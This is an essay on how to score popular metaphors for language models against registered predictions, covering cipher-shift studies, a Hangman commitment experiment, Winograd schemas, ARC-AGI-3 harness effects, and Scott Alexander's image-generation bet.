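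Timing also affects how much credit the predictions deserve. The first version, *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), presented them together with results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so readers can't tell how much the authors already knew about those models when they wrote the argument. Claude 3 came out six months later, in March 2024, so its results could test the forecast. It did well on some rare shifts but still peaked at 13, as predicted.

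### Retests on reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was a harder test because OpenAI had also used reinforcement learning to train it to reason. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) reran some of the tasks on a preview version. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. It also used more tokens on improbable answers in all four tasks where the researchers varied the answer's probability. I'd count this as a clear hit, since the prediction was a year old and o1's new training gave a reason to expect the effect to disappear.

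The effect of task frequency is less clear. On five pairs of common and rare tasks, o1 scored about the same on both versions. Some scores were too high to show a clear difference: on acronyms, o1 reached 100 per cent with first letters and 99.9 per cent with second letters. So the researchers made two of the tasks harder. o1 then sorted words better into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order when every word began with "i", and decoded rot-13 better than rot-12 when the messages were less probable. It also used far more tokens on the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks, but not on those of the other three tasks.

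Making a task harder is a sensible response to scores near 100 per cent. But the 2024 journal paper says that any setting with the predicted gap supports the claim, even if other settings show none. Under that rule the prediction can hardly fail, because someone can always try another setting. A scorer should therefore choose the tasks in advance and set a range of accuracy, say 20 to 80 per cent, within which a missing gap counts as a miss. By that standard, most of the first round on o1 counts as neither a hit nor a miss. The second round is a hit, but it should get less weight because the researchers chose the harder tasks after seeing the first results.

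Nobody seems to have repeated the whole design on the models of 2025 and 2026, but several studies cover parts of it. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports a mistake by GPT-4o, a model without o1's reasoning training. Asked to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3, it described the method correctly but answered "ranker zlmqwe". The right answer is "rakibo zlmqwe", so the model decoded the second string correctly but turned the first, which should also have been nonsense, into an English word. This is the predicted kind of error, though one example proves little.

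Newer methods seem to help most with rare cases. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025), the reasoning model o4-mini beat GPT-4o most clearly on Atbash, a cipher that reverses the alphabet and is rarer in training text than the shift cipher. *Strategy-Induct* (2026), which tests a method for writing better model instructions, reports larger gains on uncommon shifts than on common ones. That fits the middle reading, although the common shifts may have had less room for improvement.

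Programming provides a recent example of a large gap between performance on common and rare tasks. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five leading models on 80 problems in Python and in five esoteric languages, which hobbyists designed to be strange. Brainfuck programs are written with eight symbols that operate on a memory tape, and in Whitespace only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python, but the best result in any esoteric language was 9 of 80, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98.

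This result appears to support the middle reading but doesn't isolate the effect of rarity, because the prediction concerns tasks that are equally hard, and esoteric languages are difficult as well as rare. The scores also don't follow rarity within the group. GPT-5.4 did better in Befunge-98, which has 86 projects on GitHub, than in Brainfuck, which has 2,028. With the same method, it solved two problems in Shakespeare, which has 11 projects, and none in Whitespace, which has 125. These numbers are tiny, but frequency alone clearly doesn't explain them.

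The tools a model is allowed to use matter even more. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, let models work as agents on four of the same languages, with files and a place to run code. With these tools, GPT-5.4 solved 99.7 per cent of the problems, according to *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (2026), while the weakest agent, Kimi K2.5, solved 11.3 per cent. The strongest agents often wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck or Befunge code, and their scores fell sharply when the researchers forbade this. This use of Python isn't evidence either way, because a human programmer would do the same, although someone using the middle reading might see it as a retreat from a rare language to a common one.

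The agents' success doesn't refute the middle reading either. McCoy and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they expected Python code to do well on their tasks and a next-word predictor to do poorly. They stated the auxiliary assumption, that the model works without tools, before anyone ran these agents.

### Twenty questions and hidden choices

The role-play metaphor yields a prediction in the same way. An improviser has only the scene so far to go on. The metaphor therefore implies that when a chatbot answers questions about an object it claims to have thought of, every object that fits its answers so far is still possible. Shanahan and colleagues call this set of objects a superposition, and each new answer shrinks it. They predict that a regenerated final answer will sometimes name a different object. In a footnote, they make an exception for a program that records its choice in hidden notes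 or in code in the visible chat.

Anyone who believes what the chatbot says would expect the same object every time, so the prediction that the object will vary can test that view against role-play. It can't separate role-play from autocomplete, because the autocomplete metaphor also predicts that the answer will vary. A different object shows that the program hadn't fixed on one beforehand, but getting the same object ten times in a row may only mean that the model is much more likely to produce that object than any other.

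In *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), a model must pick a secret word from a fixed set, and it loses if one of its answers contradicts the earlier ones. A model that never picked a word can still win by giving consistent answers, so this version of twenty questions doesn't test whether the model chose a word at the start.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, tested commitment directly. They first argue that a program that sees only the public conversation can't reliably keep a secret. Suppose the board shows two blanks followed by "zz", and the player guesses "a". A host whose word is "jazz" must say yes, and a host whose word is "fuzz" must say no. But the program has the same text in front of it in both cases, so its probability of saying yes is the same in both. (A program that always picks "jazz" escapes the argument, because its secret is in effect stored in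 its weights.)

In the experiment, a model hosted Hangman against a scripted player. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch, they asked for the secret word. In the others, they asked whether the secret was each of five words, one at a time. All five fitted the board, and one was the word the model had revealed in the first branch. The model passed if it said yes to that word and no to the other four. A model answering yes or no at random would pass once in 32 tries.

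The researchers ran 50 games with each of four open models. When they deleted the models' private reasoning after every turn, as standard chat interfaces do, the models passed 2, 4, 12 and 12 per cent of games. When they kept the reasoning, the models passed between 82 and 98 per cent. The researchers also document the failure in the commercial versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, running GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Sonnet 4.5.

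Keeping the reasoning wasn't always enough. In a second task, the models played a patient with a secret illness for medical students to practise on, and pass rates with private reasoning ranged from 16 to 82 per cent. The lowest-scoring model, Qwen3 32B, tended strongly to reveal the diagnosis, which counts as a failure even though it doesn't show that the model failed to commit to one.

Shanahan and colleagues deserve credit for both parts of this, the improvising and the footnote about hidden notes, which they published more than two and a half years before the experiment. It is less clear how much credit the metaphor deserves, because the result follows almost by logic once someone knows that the program has access only to the conversation, with or without the comparison to an actor.

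### Keeping the known results out

Anyone who derives predictions today already knows a good deal about how the models turned out, and can use that knowledge at every step of the procedure. For example, they can choose the strong reading of the autocomplete metaphor if they are critical of it, or the middle reading if they favor it.

The same premise can lead to different predictions. McCoy and colleagues inferred from next-word training that models would be biased towards common text. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) starts from the same training but cites a mathematical argument that it amounts to training a model to plan whole sequences. On that account, a model should consider its possible continuations before it writes the first word, though the paper adds that models' actual behaviour looks more complex. People will prefer the inference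 that matches the example they saw most recently, such as GPT-4 failing at rot-12 for the first or a model planning ahead for the second.

The obvious remedy is to have the predictions made by people who don't know the results but have enough background to reason about the question. They would receive one reading of the metaphor, a plain account of how the model was built, and a description of the task. They would then say which condition they expect to be harder and how sure they are. The scorer should favour obscure results, because everyone suitable may already know a famous one such as hallucination. Many suitable people, including most linguists and statisticians, don't know the result for rot-12 against rot-13.

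Several people should derive the predictions separately. If half of them expect a gap between the two ciphers and half don't, the reading implies neither, and the scorer should drop the prediction whatever the experiment found. A second group should get the same material without the metaphor. If this group makes the same predictions, the metaphor has added nothing to the account of how the model works. The twenty-questions prediction might well fail this check.

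A language model whose training data ends before the result could also derive the predictions. It can easily repeat the exercise a hundred times, with and without the metaphor. There is some precedent for this, since *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), on predicting misbehaviour from training data, cites a 2025 project that used language models to predict the results of AI experiments. However, it is hard to guarantee that the model doesn't know the result, because developers' cut-off dates are approximate and a model that can't recite the 51 and 13 per cent may still have absorbed the gist of them. Models old enough to rule this out are also worse at reasoning, so a poor derivation may reflect badly on the model and not on the metaphor.

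A scorer who can find neither suitable people nor a suitable model can at least test the reading on a new case. McCoy and colleagues did this on a small scale when they made up "Boar Etruscan", a version of Pig Latin that ends words in "-uv" instead of "-ay". *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes another suitable test, in which researchers give a model strings of random letters and ask which shift produced them. Random letters don't favour any shift, so a steady preference must come from the model. The paper uses Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2. For any other model, someone using the middle reading could record the prediction that it will favour shifts of 1, 3 and 13, and then run the test.

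## Writing a list of failures that can count against a metaphor

A failure list is a set of tasks that a metaphor's users predict models will fail. It covers a whole ability, such as keeping track of where things are, whereas the prediction about cipher shifts concerns one habit of one model. People can keep testing new models against the list for years. Critics of language models have published many similar lists, but most of them record failures that had already happened and leave out the details that would let a later success count against anyone.

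### What to settle in advance

Whoever writes the list should do six things before any model takes the test:

1. Name the ability, and check with a group of people that each item has an agreed answer.
2. Write many items and keep them unpublished.
3. Set a pass mark.
4. Set a date on which the claim expires.
5. Fix the auxiliary assumptions, which are the prompt, the number of tries, the tools allowed and the system that counts.
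6. Say what the metaphor's users will give up if a model passes.

An invented entry for the strong reading of "autocomplete", on which a model has only surface patterns, might read: "Until the end of 2027, no language model working without tools will correctly answer at least 90 per cent of 400 unpublished questions about where an object is at the end of a short story. Each model gets one try per question, with a prompt published today. If a model passes, we will stop saying that language models only match word patterns."

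The number of items matters because of luck. If a model's true accuracy is 90 per cent, its score on $n$ items typically strays from that by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{n}}$$

which is 1.5 percentage points for 400 items and 12 points for six.

### Marcus's lists of 2020

Gary Marcus published his first list of failures in January 2020, in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* in The Gradient. He gave GPT-2 the start of a sentence and let it continue. In its continuations, two trophies on a table plus another made five, and four plates with one cookie each held 24 cookies. Someone who grew up in Athens correctly spoke Greek, but a person from Mykonos spoke Creole. Marcus concluded that the program's knowledge was "superficial and unreliable" and that it was time to consider investing in different approaches.

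GPT-3 followed in May. That August, Marcus and Davis (2020) published six of its failures in *GPT-3, Bloviator*. In one, a thirsty person with a cold absentmindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer with stained trousers goes to court in a bathing suit. Marcus and Davis also describe GPT-3 as performing "something like a massive act of cutting and pasting", a metaphor similar to the parrot. They use it to explain the first failure, saying that "You are now dead", or something like it, often follows text about a thirsty person who can't smell a drink and swallows it anyway.

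The same article quotes Douglas Summers-Stay, the colleague who ran the prompts, comparing GPT-3 to an improv actor who never breaks character and knows the world only from books. In a scene about someone who can't smell their drink, an improviser might well have the character die too. The grape juice example therefore doesn't help us choose between the cut-and-paste and role-play metaphors.

Neither list is a forecast. Marcus and Davis argued that more data produces more fluent language but not "trustworthy intelligence", but they didn't name a task that the next model would fail, or give a date. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020), the page with their full results, reports 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers in 157 runs, and calls these numbers "essentially meaningless". Marcus and Davis had designed the prompts to be hard,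 tried them first on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped the ones it handled well without keeping a record of them. The results show that GPT-3 could fail in these ways, but not how often it did.

Some of this wasn't their choice. OpenAI hadn't given them access to the model, so Summers-Stay had to run the prompts, and testing 400 items through someone else's account would have been difficult.

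### The reruns

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander gave the old prompts, word for word, to a newer version of GPT-3. He reports in *My Bet* that it got between five and seven right out of nine that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly the answers are judged. Of the six from the August article, it got four right and one half right. He also tried a similar example alongside each prompt, in case OpenAI had trained the model on Marcus's own wording. Alexander argued that the next model corrects each such failure within a year or two, and said this was why he had agreed to a bet with one of his readers about image generators. He added that none of this proved Marcus wrong about what language models lack.

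The range is five to seven because some items have no agreed answer. Marcus had counted it as an error when GPT-2 made a person from Trenton, New Jersey, a fluent Spanish speaker, and the newer GPT-3 did the same. Alexander defended the answer because Americans who grew up speaking English rarely announce that they are fluent in it, and because GPT-3 had gone on to write as a proud Latina. Marcus could have prevented the dispute by asking thirty people to complete the sentence before he put it on the list.

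Davis and Marcus objected that Alexander had retested only the old failures, so he could detect improvement but not decline. They reran their whole collection in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* and found that successes had risen from 45 to 50 per cent and failures had fallen from 45 to 40 per cent. Some answers had become worse. For example, GPT-3 was right in 2020 that seven frogs remain when two of six leave a log and three join, but got this wrong in 2022.

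To strengthen their objection, suppose a model gives random answers, gets each prompt right 45 per cent of the time, and never changes. If we rerun six prompts it failed, we should expect it to get 2.7 right, and it will get four or more right about one time in four. This exaggerates the effect, since prompts that a model failed once are probably harder than average. Even so, 4.5 out of six is weak evidence that anything improved.

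The full rerun is also weak evidence, in the other direction. With 157 runs in 2020 and 80 in 2022, luck alone typically shifts the difference by about seven points, so the results are consistent with both a fifteen-point gain and a small decline. Distinguishing a real five-point gain from luck would take around 800 prompts each time. Davis and Marcus were also comparing the new total with one they had called meaningless two years earlier.

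GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports that it answered all fifteen of Alexander's prompts correctly.

### Testing a phenomenon instead of a string

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, his reply to Alexander, Marcus accepts that later models had fixed some of the examples. He argues that "the general phenomena" matter, not the specific strings he and Davis tested, and that the test is whether those phenomena recur. He names them using the headings from the August article, including biological, physical and social reasoning and tracking objects and people. In his view, no model had solved any of them.

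He has a point, since nobody needs to know about cranberry juice in particular. But a model can't pass or fail a heading such as "physical reasoning". The reply is testable only if the list has written instructions for making new items under each heading, and a pool of items made by following them. The scorer publishes a randomly chosen half of the pool, keeps the other half private, and tests each new model on both halves.

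| Published half | Hidden half | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Stays low | Developers repaired the strings, and Marcus is right about the phenomenon |
| Improves | Improves as much | The models got better at the ability |
| Stays low | Stays low | The failure persists |

The list also needs a rate. Marcus offered to bet that if OpenAI gave him and Davis unrestricted access to GPT-4, they would find "lots of examples" of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. Say they try 500 prompts that day, and the model gets 99 per cent of such prompts right. They should still expect five failures, and the chance that they find at least one is

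$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.993$$

Almost any model would lose that bet, so we learn little from winning it. Marcus allowed that there might be fewer howlers per attempt than with GPT-3. A list of failures can measure that rate, provided that someone decides beforehand what rate is too high, preferably by giving the same questions to people.

When GPT-4 arrived, Marcus instead complained in *GPT-4's successes, and GPT-4's failures* that, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed the training data, there was "no way of anticipating which problems it will work on". That may have been true, and OpenAI was responsible for the secrecy. But anyone who can't anticipate a model's failures can't list them in advance, and shouldn't later present a new failure as one the metaphor led them to expect.

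The sixth requirement, saying what a pass would change, is the one that people most often skip. *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, an essay on the psychologist Steven Pinker's website, doubts that each new GPT will avoid the blunders of the one before. It then adds that even if they did, this wouldn't show that the models are approaching general intelligence. The doubt can be scored. The addition is reasonable if it means that a pass would be weak evidence, but a pass can't be no evidence at all if the blunders were evidence. Let $H$ be the claim that a model understands what it writes. Then

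$$P(H) = P(\text{pass})\,P(H \mid \text{pass}) + P(\text{fail})\,P(H \mid \text{fail})$$

If failing a test would lower the probability that a metaphor is accurate, passing has to raise it, because the probability before the test is an average of the two probabilities after it, weighted by how likely each result is. The rise can be tiny when everybody expected a pass, but critics who expected a failure have to raise their probability by more.

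### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Davis posted another batch of GPT-3's mistakes in 2022, in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*. He describes them as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure" and says he left out some trials with Winograd schemas, on which he had been confident that GPT-3 would do well. He had written most of those schemas himself twelve years earlier, for a test that seemed far beyond any program of the time.

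The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the test. In one example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too large, and the program must say what is too large. Changing "large" to "small" switches the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Each schema is a pair of sentences like this, and the program sees one of the two, chosen at random, so a program that always picks the nearer noun will get half of them right, the same as one that guesses. Levesque also excluded pairs that a program could solve through word associations alone. He wouldn't have allowed a sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because it was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur in the same text.

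Levesque claimed that Winograd schemas measure understanding. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) says it seemed reasonable in 2011 to suppose that a program would need common-sense knowledge to pass, as people do. Under the rules, any score reliably above 50 per cent counted as a significant step in understanding, and a score close to 100 per cent counted as the human level, though people get about 95. The test was very good by the standards of most failure lists, because it named an ability, anyone could grade the answers, and Davis kept some of the items unpublished.

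The best of six programs at the only competition, held in 2016, scored 58 per cent on a preliminary round of similar pronoun questions. In May 2019 a language model reached 72.5 per cent on the standard set of 273 sentences, and another reached 90.1 per cent that November. Between those two results, a model scored 89.0 per cent on a version whose test items came from an unpublished collection, so it can't have just memorized the answers from the web.

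Kocijan and Davis wrote *The Defeat* with Marcus, one other colleague, and Leora Morgenstern, who had helped develop the challenge. They concede that the models did well "in contrast to our expectations and predictions". They conclude that the test was natural for people and easy to grade but was never an adequate test of common sense, because a program can work out what a pronoun refers to without reasoning as people do. Their lessons for whoever writes the next test include being wary of proxies, which are easy tasks that stand in for a larger ability, and not assuming that a machine must solve a problem the way people do.

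Part of their case is that the items were flawed. Other researchers had found that 37 of the 273 could be solved from word associations. In one, a storm drops a tree through a roof, and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. People talk about repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees. But these 37 items can't account for the score of 90.1 per cent, or 246 correct answers. Even if the model got all of them right, it got 209 of the other 236, or 89 per cent. A more serious criticism comes from a 2021 study by Yanai Elazar and colleagues, which Kocijan and colleagues cite. Existing models scored significantly lower when the researchers tightened the grading and changed the training and the form of the task.

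A scorer can record the creators' claim that the task requires common sense as a failed prediction, and they agree that it was. The strong reading of "autocomplete" also did badly, since Levesque had designed the schemas so that simple word association would fail. That failure counts against the metaphor whether or not the models have common sense, although Elazar's results make it weaker evidence.

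The clearest hit belongs to Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. In an email to Davis in February 2011 he predicted that the challenge would spawn "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved it without solving the problem of understanding. Ed Hovy, another researcher, told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably crack it. Kocijan, who built the first system to do much better than chance, was a graduate student at the time. (These remarks were private, so we know of them only because *The Defeat* records them.)

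At a conference in 2012, Craig Boutilier asked the creators whether they would be convinced of a system's intelligence if it passed. They didn't write down their answer, which would have been the sixth item on their list, so we can't tell how much of the 2022 conclusion they would have accepted in advance.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the choice of system

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. François Chollet, an AI researcher, began it in 2019. In the first two versions, the solver works out the rule behind a few coloured grids and applies it to another grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, reports that scores on the first version stayed below 20 per cent until 2024, and that each new version was designed to fix weaknesses that progress on the previous one had exposed. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the best models scored 3 per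 cent on the second version, and treats anything under 5 per cent as noise. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8 per cent on that version. Because a harder version usually follows, a critic who claims that "models can't do ARC" should name the version, so that the claim can be proved wrong.

The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning by trial and error. Leading models scored under 1 per cent that spring. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, a personal note, gives 0.43 for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.7, against a human baseline of 100.

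How well a model plays depends heavily on the harness, the software that passes it each frame of the game and controls what it can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports what its staff found when they watched GPT-5.6 Sol play badly. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. It kept a record of the moves with brief notes, but dropped the oldest part once the history grew past 175,000 characters. When OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and had the model summarize old material instead of dropping it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. Losing their private reasoning had also hurt the models in the Hangman experiment.

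*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the test, gives results from that September for both kinds of harness. The standard harness is the same for every company and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter uses the memory features that the developer built for the model.

| Model, 2026 | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
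|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July, public games only | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

Suppose a user of the autocomplete metaphor had predicted in March that no language model would reach 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the year. The prediction fails if scores with the adapter count, but on the standard harness it had still not failed by November. Each side could cite a true number. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports the 99.9, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* contrasts it with the 62.7. Comparing an early score on one harness with a late score on the other would be a mistake, because it mixes progress in the model with a change in the test. On the standard harness alone, scores still rose enormously within 2026, from under 1 per cent to 70.

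Chollet has proposed a sensible rule for which harnesses should count. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he rules out software built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, and accepts general settings available to every customer. The 100 per cent score counts under this rule. Someone who said in March that their claim was about what a model can do with only its own written notes should use the 70.3 per cent score instead. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

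The pass mark can be ambiguous too. A score on ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of moves a model needs with the number people needed, rather than measuring the share of games won. The human baseline is 100 per cent, but OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48. "Below human level" could therefore mean below 100 or below 48, and GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7 is below human level only in the first sense.

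Before the launch, ARC Prize had also expected that people would still need fewer moves than machines, even in games that both could finish. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. When ARC Prize published the scores, it reported that its expectation had been wrong. It had also said at the launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove general intelligence, whereas the creators of the Winograd challenge had made no statement of that kind.

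Besides changing the harness, one can change the system by changing what kind of program counts as a language model. In 2022 Marcus limited his claim to language models on their own, "unless hybridized with symbolic systems", meaning programs that manipulate explicit symbols by rules. While GPT-6 Astra played, it wrote itself notes in a compact algebra of its own, recording where objects were and which moves to make in which order. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds symbolic models of the world, and says the key question is how robust the ability is. His 2022 wording doesn't settle whether a network that invents its own notation is a hybrid or a language model on its own doing what he doubted it could, though two more sentences would have. His example was Jurassic-X, which its developers had built as a hybrid,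 and this suggests that he had engineered parts in mind.

### Contamination and poor prompting

A critic can explain away a model's success by saying that the test items were in its training data, and a defender can explain away a failure by saying that someone prompted it badly. Each excuse is sometimes correct, so a list of failures should make it possible to check both.

In the comments on the report of GPT-4's fifteen correct answers, one person strongly suspected that OpenAI had put Marcus's questions into the training data. Another replied that the web pages containing those questions mostly show GPT-3's wrong answers. A program that only repeats what it has read should then have repeated the mistakes, so someone who uses the parrot metaphor can't easily explain the correct answers this way. The reply is slightly overstated, because Marcus and Davis had explained several of the right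 answers in their article, such as tipping the table on its side to get it through the door. A third commenter reworded a couple of the prompts and found that GPT-4 did just as well. Rewording prompts is the right kind of check, but it needs hundreds of items.

The excuse that the prompt was at fault is equally old. Marcus and Davis foresaw it in 2020. They showed that GPT-3 would answer that the grape juice was safe if they first explained that some mixtures are dangerous and others are fine, and then offered two options. They complained that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?* reports that GPT-3 answered Marcus's GPT-2 questions well after a prompt cast it as the physicist Stephen Hawking, who answers "clearly and correctly". Alexander also reworded the prompts he thought were unfair and got better answers.

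Extra tries make this worse. If a model is right 30 per cent of the time and a defender counts any success in five tries, the apparent success rate is

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$$

A critic who tries five wordings and prints the worst answer distorts the result just as badly the other way.

OpenAI's work on ARC-AGI-3 shows how to test the excuse that a model failed because of how it was prompted. Its staff named the two settings they blamed, changed them, and measured the difference on the same games. A failure list can include a similar test by having the critic and the defender each submit one prompt and one set of general settings, tuned only on the published half of the items, before anyone runs the hidden items. The scorer runs both submissions with the same number of tries and reports both results. This prevents the defender from blaming the prompt when their own fails, and the critic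 from claiming that the defender kept rewording it until something worked.

Hidden items also protect the defender, because the critic has to write them before seeing what the model gets wrong. The critic can prove that nobody swapped them afterwards by publishing a cryptographic hash of the file on the first day. The hash is a short string computed from the file that reveals nothing about the contents but changes if anyone edits a single letter.

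Keeping items hidden takes a lot of work. Davis could write about three good Winograd schemas an hour, and at that pace 400 would take more than three working weeks. Items also become less secret with use, because testing a company's model usually means sending the questions to its servers. ARC Prize divides its games into public, semi-private and fully private sets. A smaller project could use each hidden batch once and then publish it.

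Neither precaution stops a developer from training a model on thousands of similar puzzles. Such training isn't contamination in the strict sense, because the test items and close copies of them stay out of the training data. Kocijan and colleagues suspect that developers will always be able to do this for tests made of many small questions of one type. Whether it spoils the result depends on the metaphor. Someone who says that models can only repeat what they have read should accept success on new items as evidence against that claim, even after heavy practice. But someone who says that models learn a new kind of task much more slowly than people do can fairly ask how much the model practiced. The list should therefore specify how much practice on similar puzzles a model is allowed.

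## Using public bets

In 2022 Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find lots of failures in GPT-4 within a day, on terms so loose that he would have won with almost any model. Someone asked to take the other side of a bet has a reason to notice loose terms that a critic working alone on a list of failures doesn't have. A good bet also has a deadline, a judge and odds.

A bet doesn't record why either side expects to win, and most bets pay the same whether the loser was nearly right or far off. People can also refuse to bet. Marcus (2026) says in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that he twice offered Musk a million-dollar bet against Musk's forecasts of superhuman AI, and that Musk never replied. We can't infer much from his silence, since people ignore offers for many reasons.

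A scorer can treat a public bet as a registered prediction with a resolution criterion. The bet belongs in a metaphor's record only if one of the bettors argued from the metaphor, which is rare.

### Five pictures in three years

Alexander's bet with one of his readers concerned DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2022. When asked for a red sphere on a blue cube, with a yellow pyramid to the right and a green table underneath, it drew most of the shapes and colours but put them in the wrong places. It lacked what researchers call compositionality, the ability to build a whole out of parts in the way a description specifies. Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most of this and that the problems would go away with "a few months" of research.

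Alexander tells the story in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025). Commenters objected that AI was just a "stochastic parrot" and that following a prompt exactly would take a new paradigm. One of them, Vitor, was more definite, writing that the task needed "an actual internal world model" and that language models had the same weakness, since they did well only with vague requests such as poetry. Truly solving the problem seemed "AI-complete" to him (about as hard as building a general AI), and he offered to bet on it.

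They agreed that on 1 June 2025 Alexander would pick the best image generator available and give it five prompts:

1. Stained glass: a woman in a library, and on her shoulder a raven with a key in its mouth.
2. Oil painting: a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat.
3. Digital art: a child riding a llama through a desert, with a bell on the llama's tail.
4. 3D render: an astronaut in space who is holding a fox, and the fox has lipstick on.
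5. Pixel art: a farmer inside a cathedral with a red basketball in his hands.

The model would make ten images for each prompt. It would pass a prompt if at least one of the ten was correct "in every particular", and Alexander needed it to pass three of the five prompts to win. The loser would pay $100. If the bettors disagreed about the images, Gwern Branwen, who had tried the octopus prompts on GPT-3, would judge.

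The ten tries make these terms easier than they look. Suppose a model draws each scene correctly only one time in ten. It then passes a given prompt with probability $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.651$, and passes at least three of the five with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.651^{k}\, 0.349^{5-k} \approx 0.77$$

So a model that got nine pictures in ten wrong would probably have won the bet for Alexander.

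In September 2022 he announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that it already had. Google had let him try the prompts on its generator, Imagen, which would not draw people, so he replaced the people with robots. He counted the cat, the llama and the basketball as passes. He conceded that the robot, which wore a little hat, was only "sort of" a farmer, but he passed it because the original bet hadn't asked for a robot.

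Many readers disagreed, and Edwin Chen, whose company Surge AI employs people to evaluate AI output, had ten of these evaluators grade the pictures. Most accepted the cat. They split evenly over whether a globe at the llama's rear was a bell on its tail, and nobody thought that the robot looked like a farmer or that the fox wore lipstick. Surge AI also showed people the pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts, and nobody guessed a bell on a tail. The company concluded that only one prompt had clearly passed and that the bet should stay open, and Alexander agreed to wait.

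| Images from | Model | Who graded them | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | 2 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing | 5 of 5 |

Other people had meanwhile begun to forecast Chen's verdict. On Metaculus, the 85 forecasters who answered *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) put the chance that a model would satisfy Chen by the end of 2023 at 90 per cent. People trading on such questions in prediction markets put it at 62 per cent. In January 2024 Chen's team accepted DALL-E 3's images of the cat and the farmer but rejected the rest, which made some of the forecasters furious. The raven didn't have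 the key in its mouth, the bell still wasn't on the llama's tail, and the astronaut wasn't quite holding the fox.

The forecasters had to predict both how good the models would get and how strictly Chen would grade. The pictures had improved a great deal, so the forecasters may have been roughly right about the models and wrong about Chen. A scorer who treated the 90 per cent as a forecast of what image models could do would mark it down too heavily.

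On 1 June 2025, GPT-4o got all five scenes right, each on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Alexander now thought the judges had been right to reject the earlier models, which had got some scenes right by coincidence.

Alexander won the bet, but his original forecast was wrong. He had expected the problems to go away within months, but after a year and a half the best model passed two out of five prompts by Surge AI's count. A record of the bet alone would miss this error because the bet allowed three years, so the record should also include his original remark.

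### Marcus's objection and Vitor's complaint

Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, accepted that Alexander had won but called it "a stupid bet". Alexander's victory post began by saying he had bet that AI would "master image compositionality", and Marcus replied that five prompts can't show mastery of anything. The prompts had also been public for three years, so a developer could have trained a model on them. Within minutes Marcus found prompts that GPT-4o failed. One asked for five figures on a stage: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. In the first of four attempts, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had a wheel. The other three had similar mistakes.

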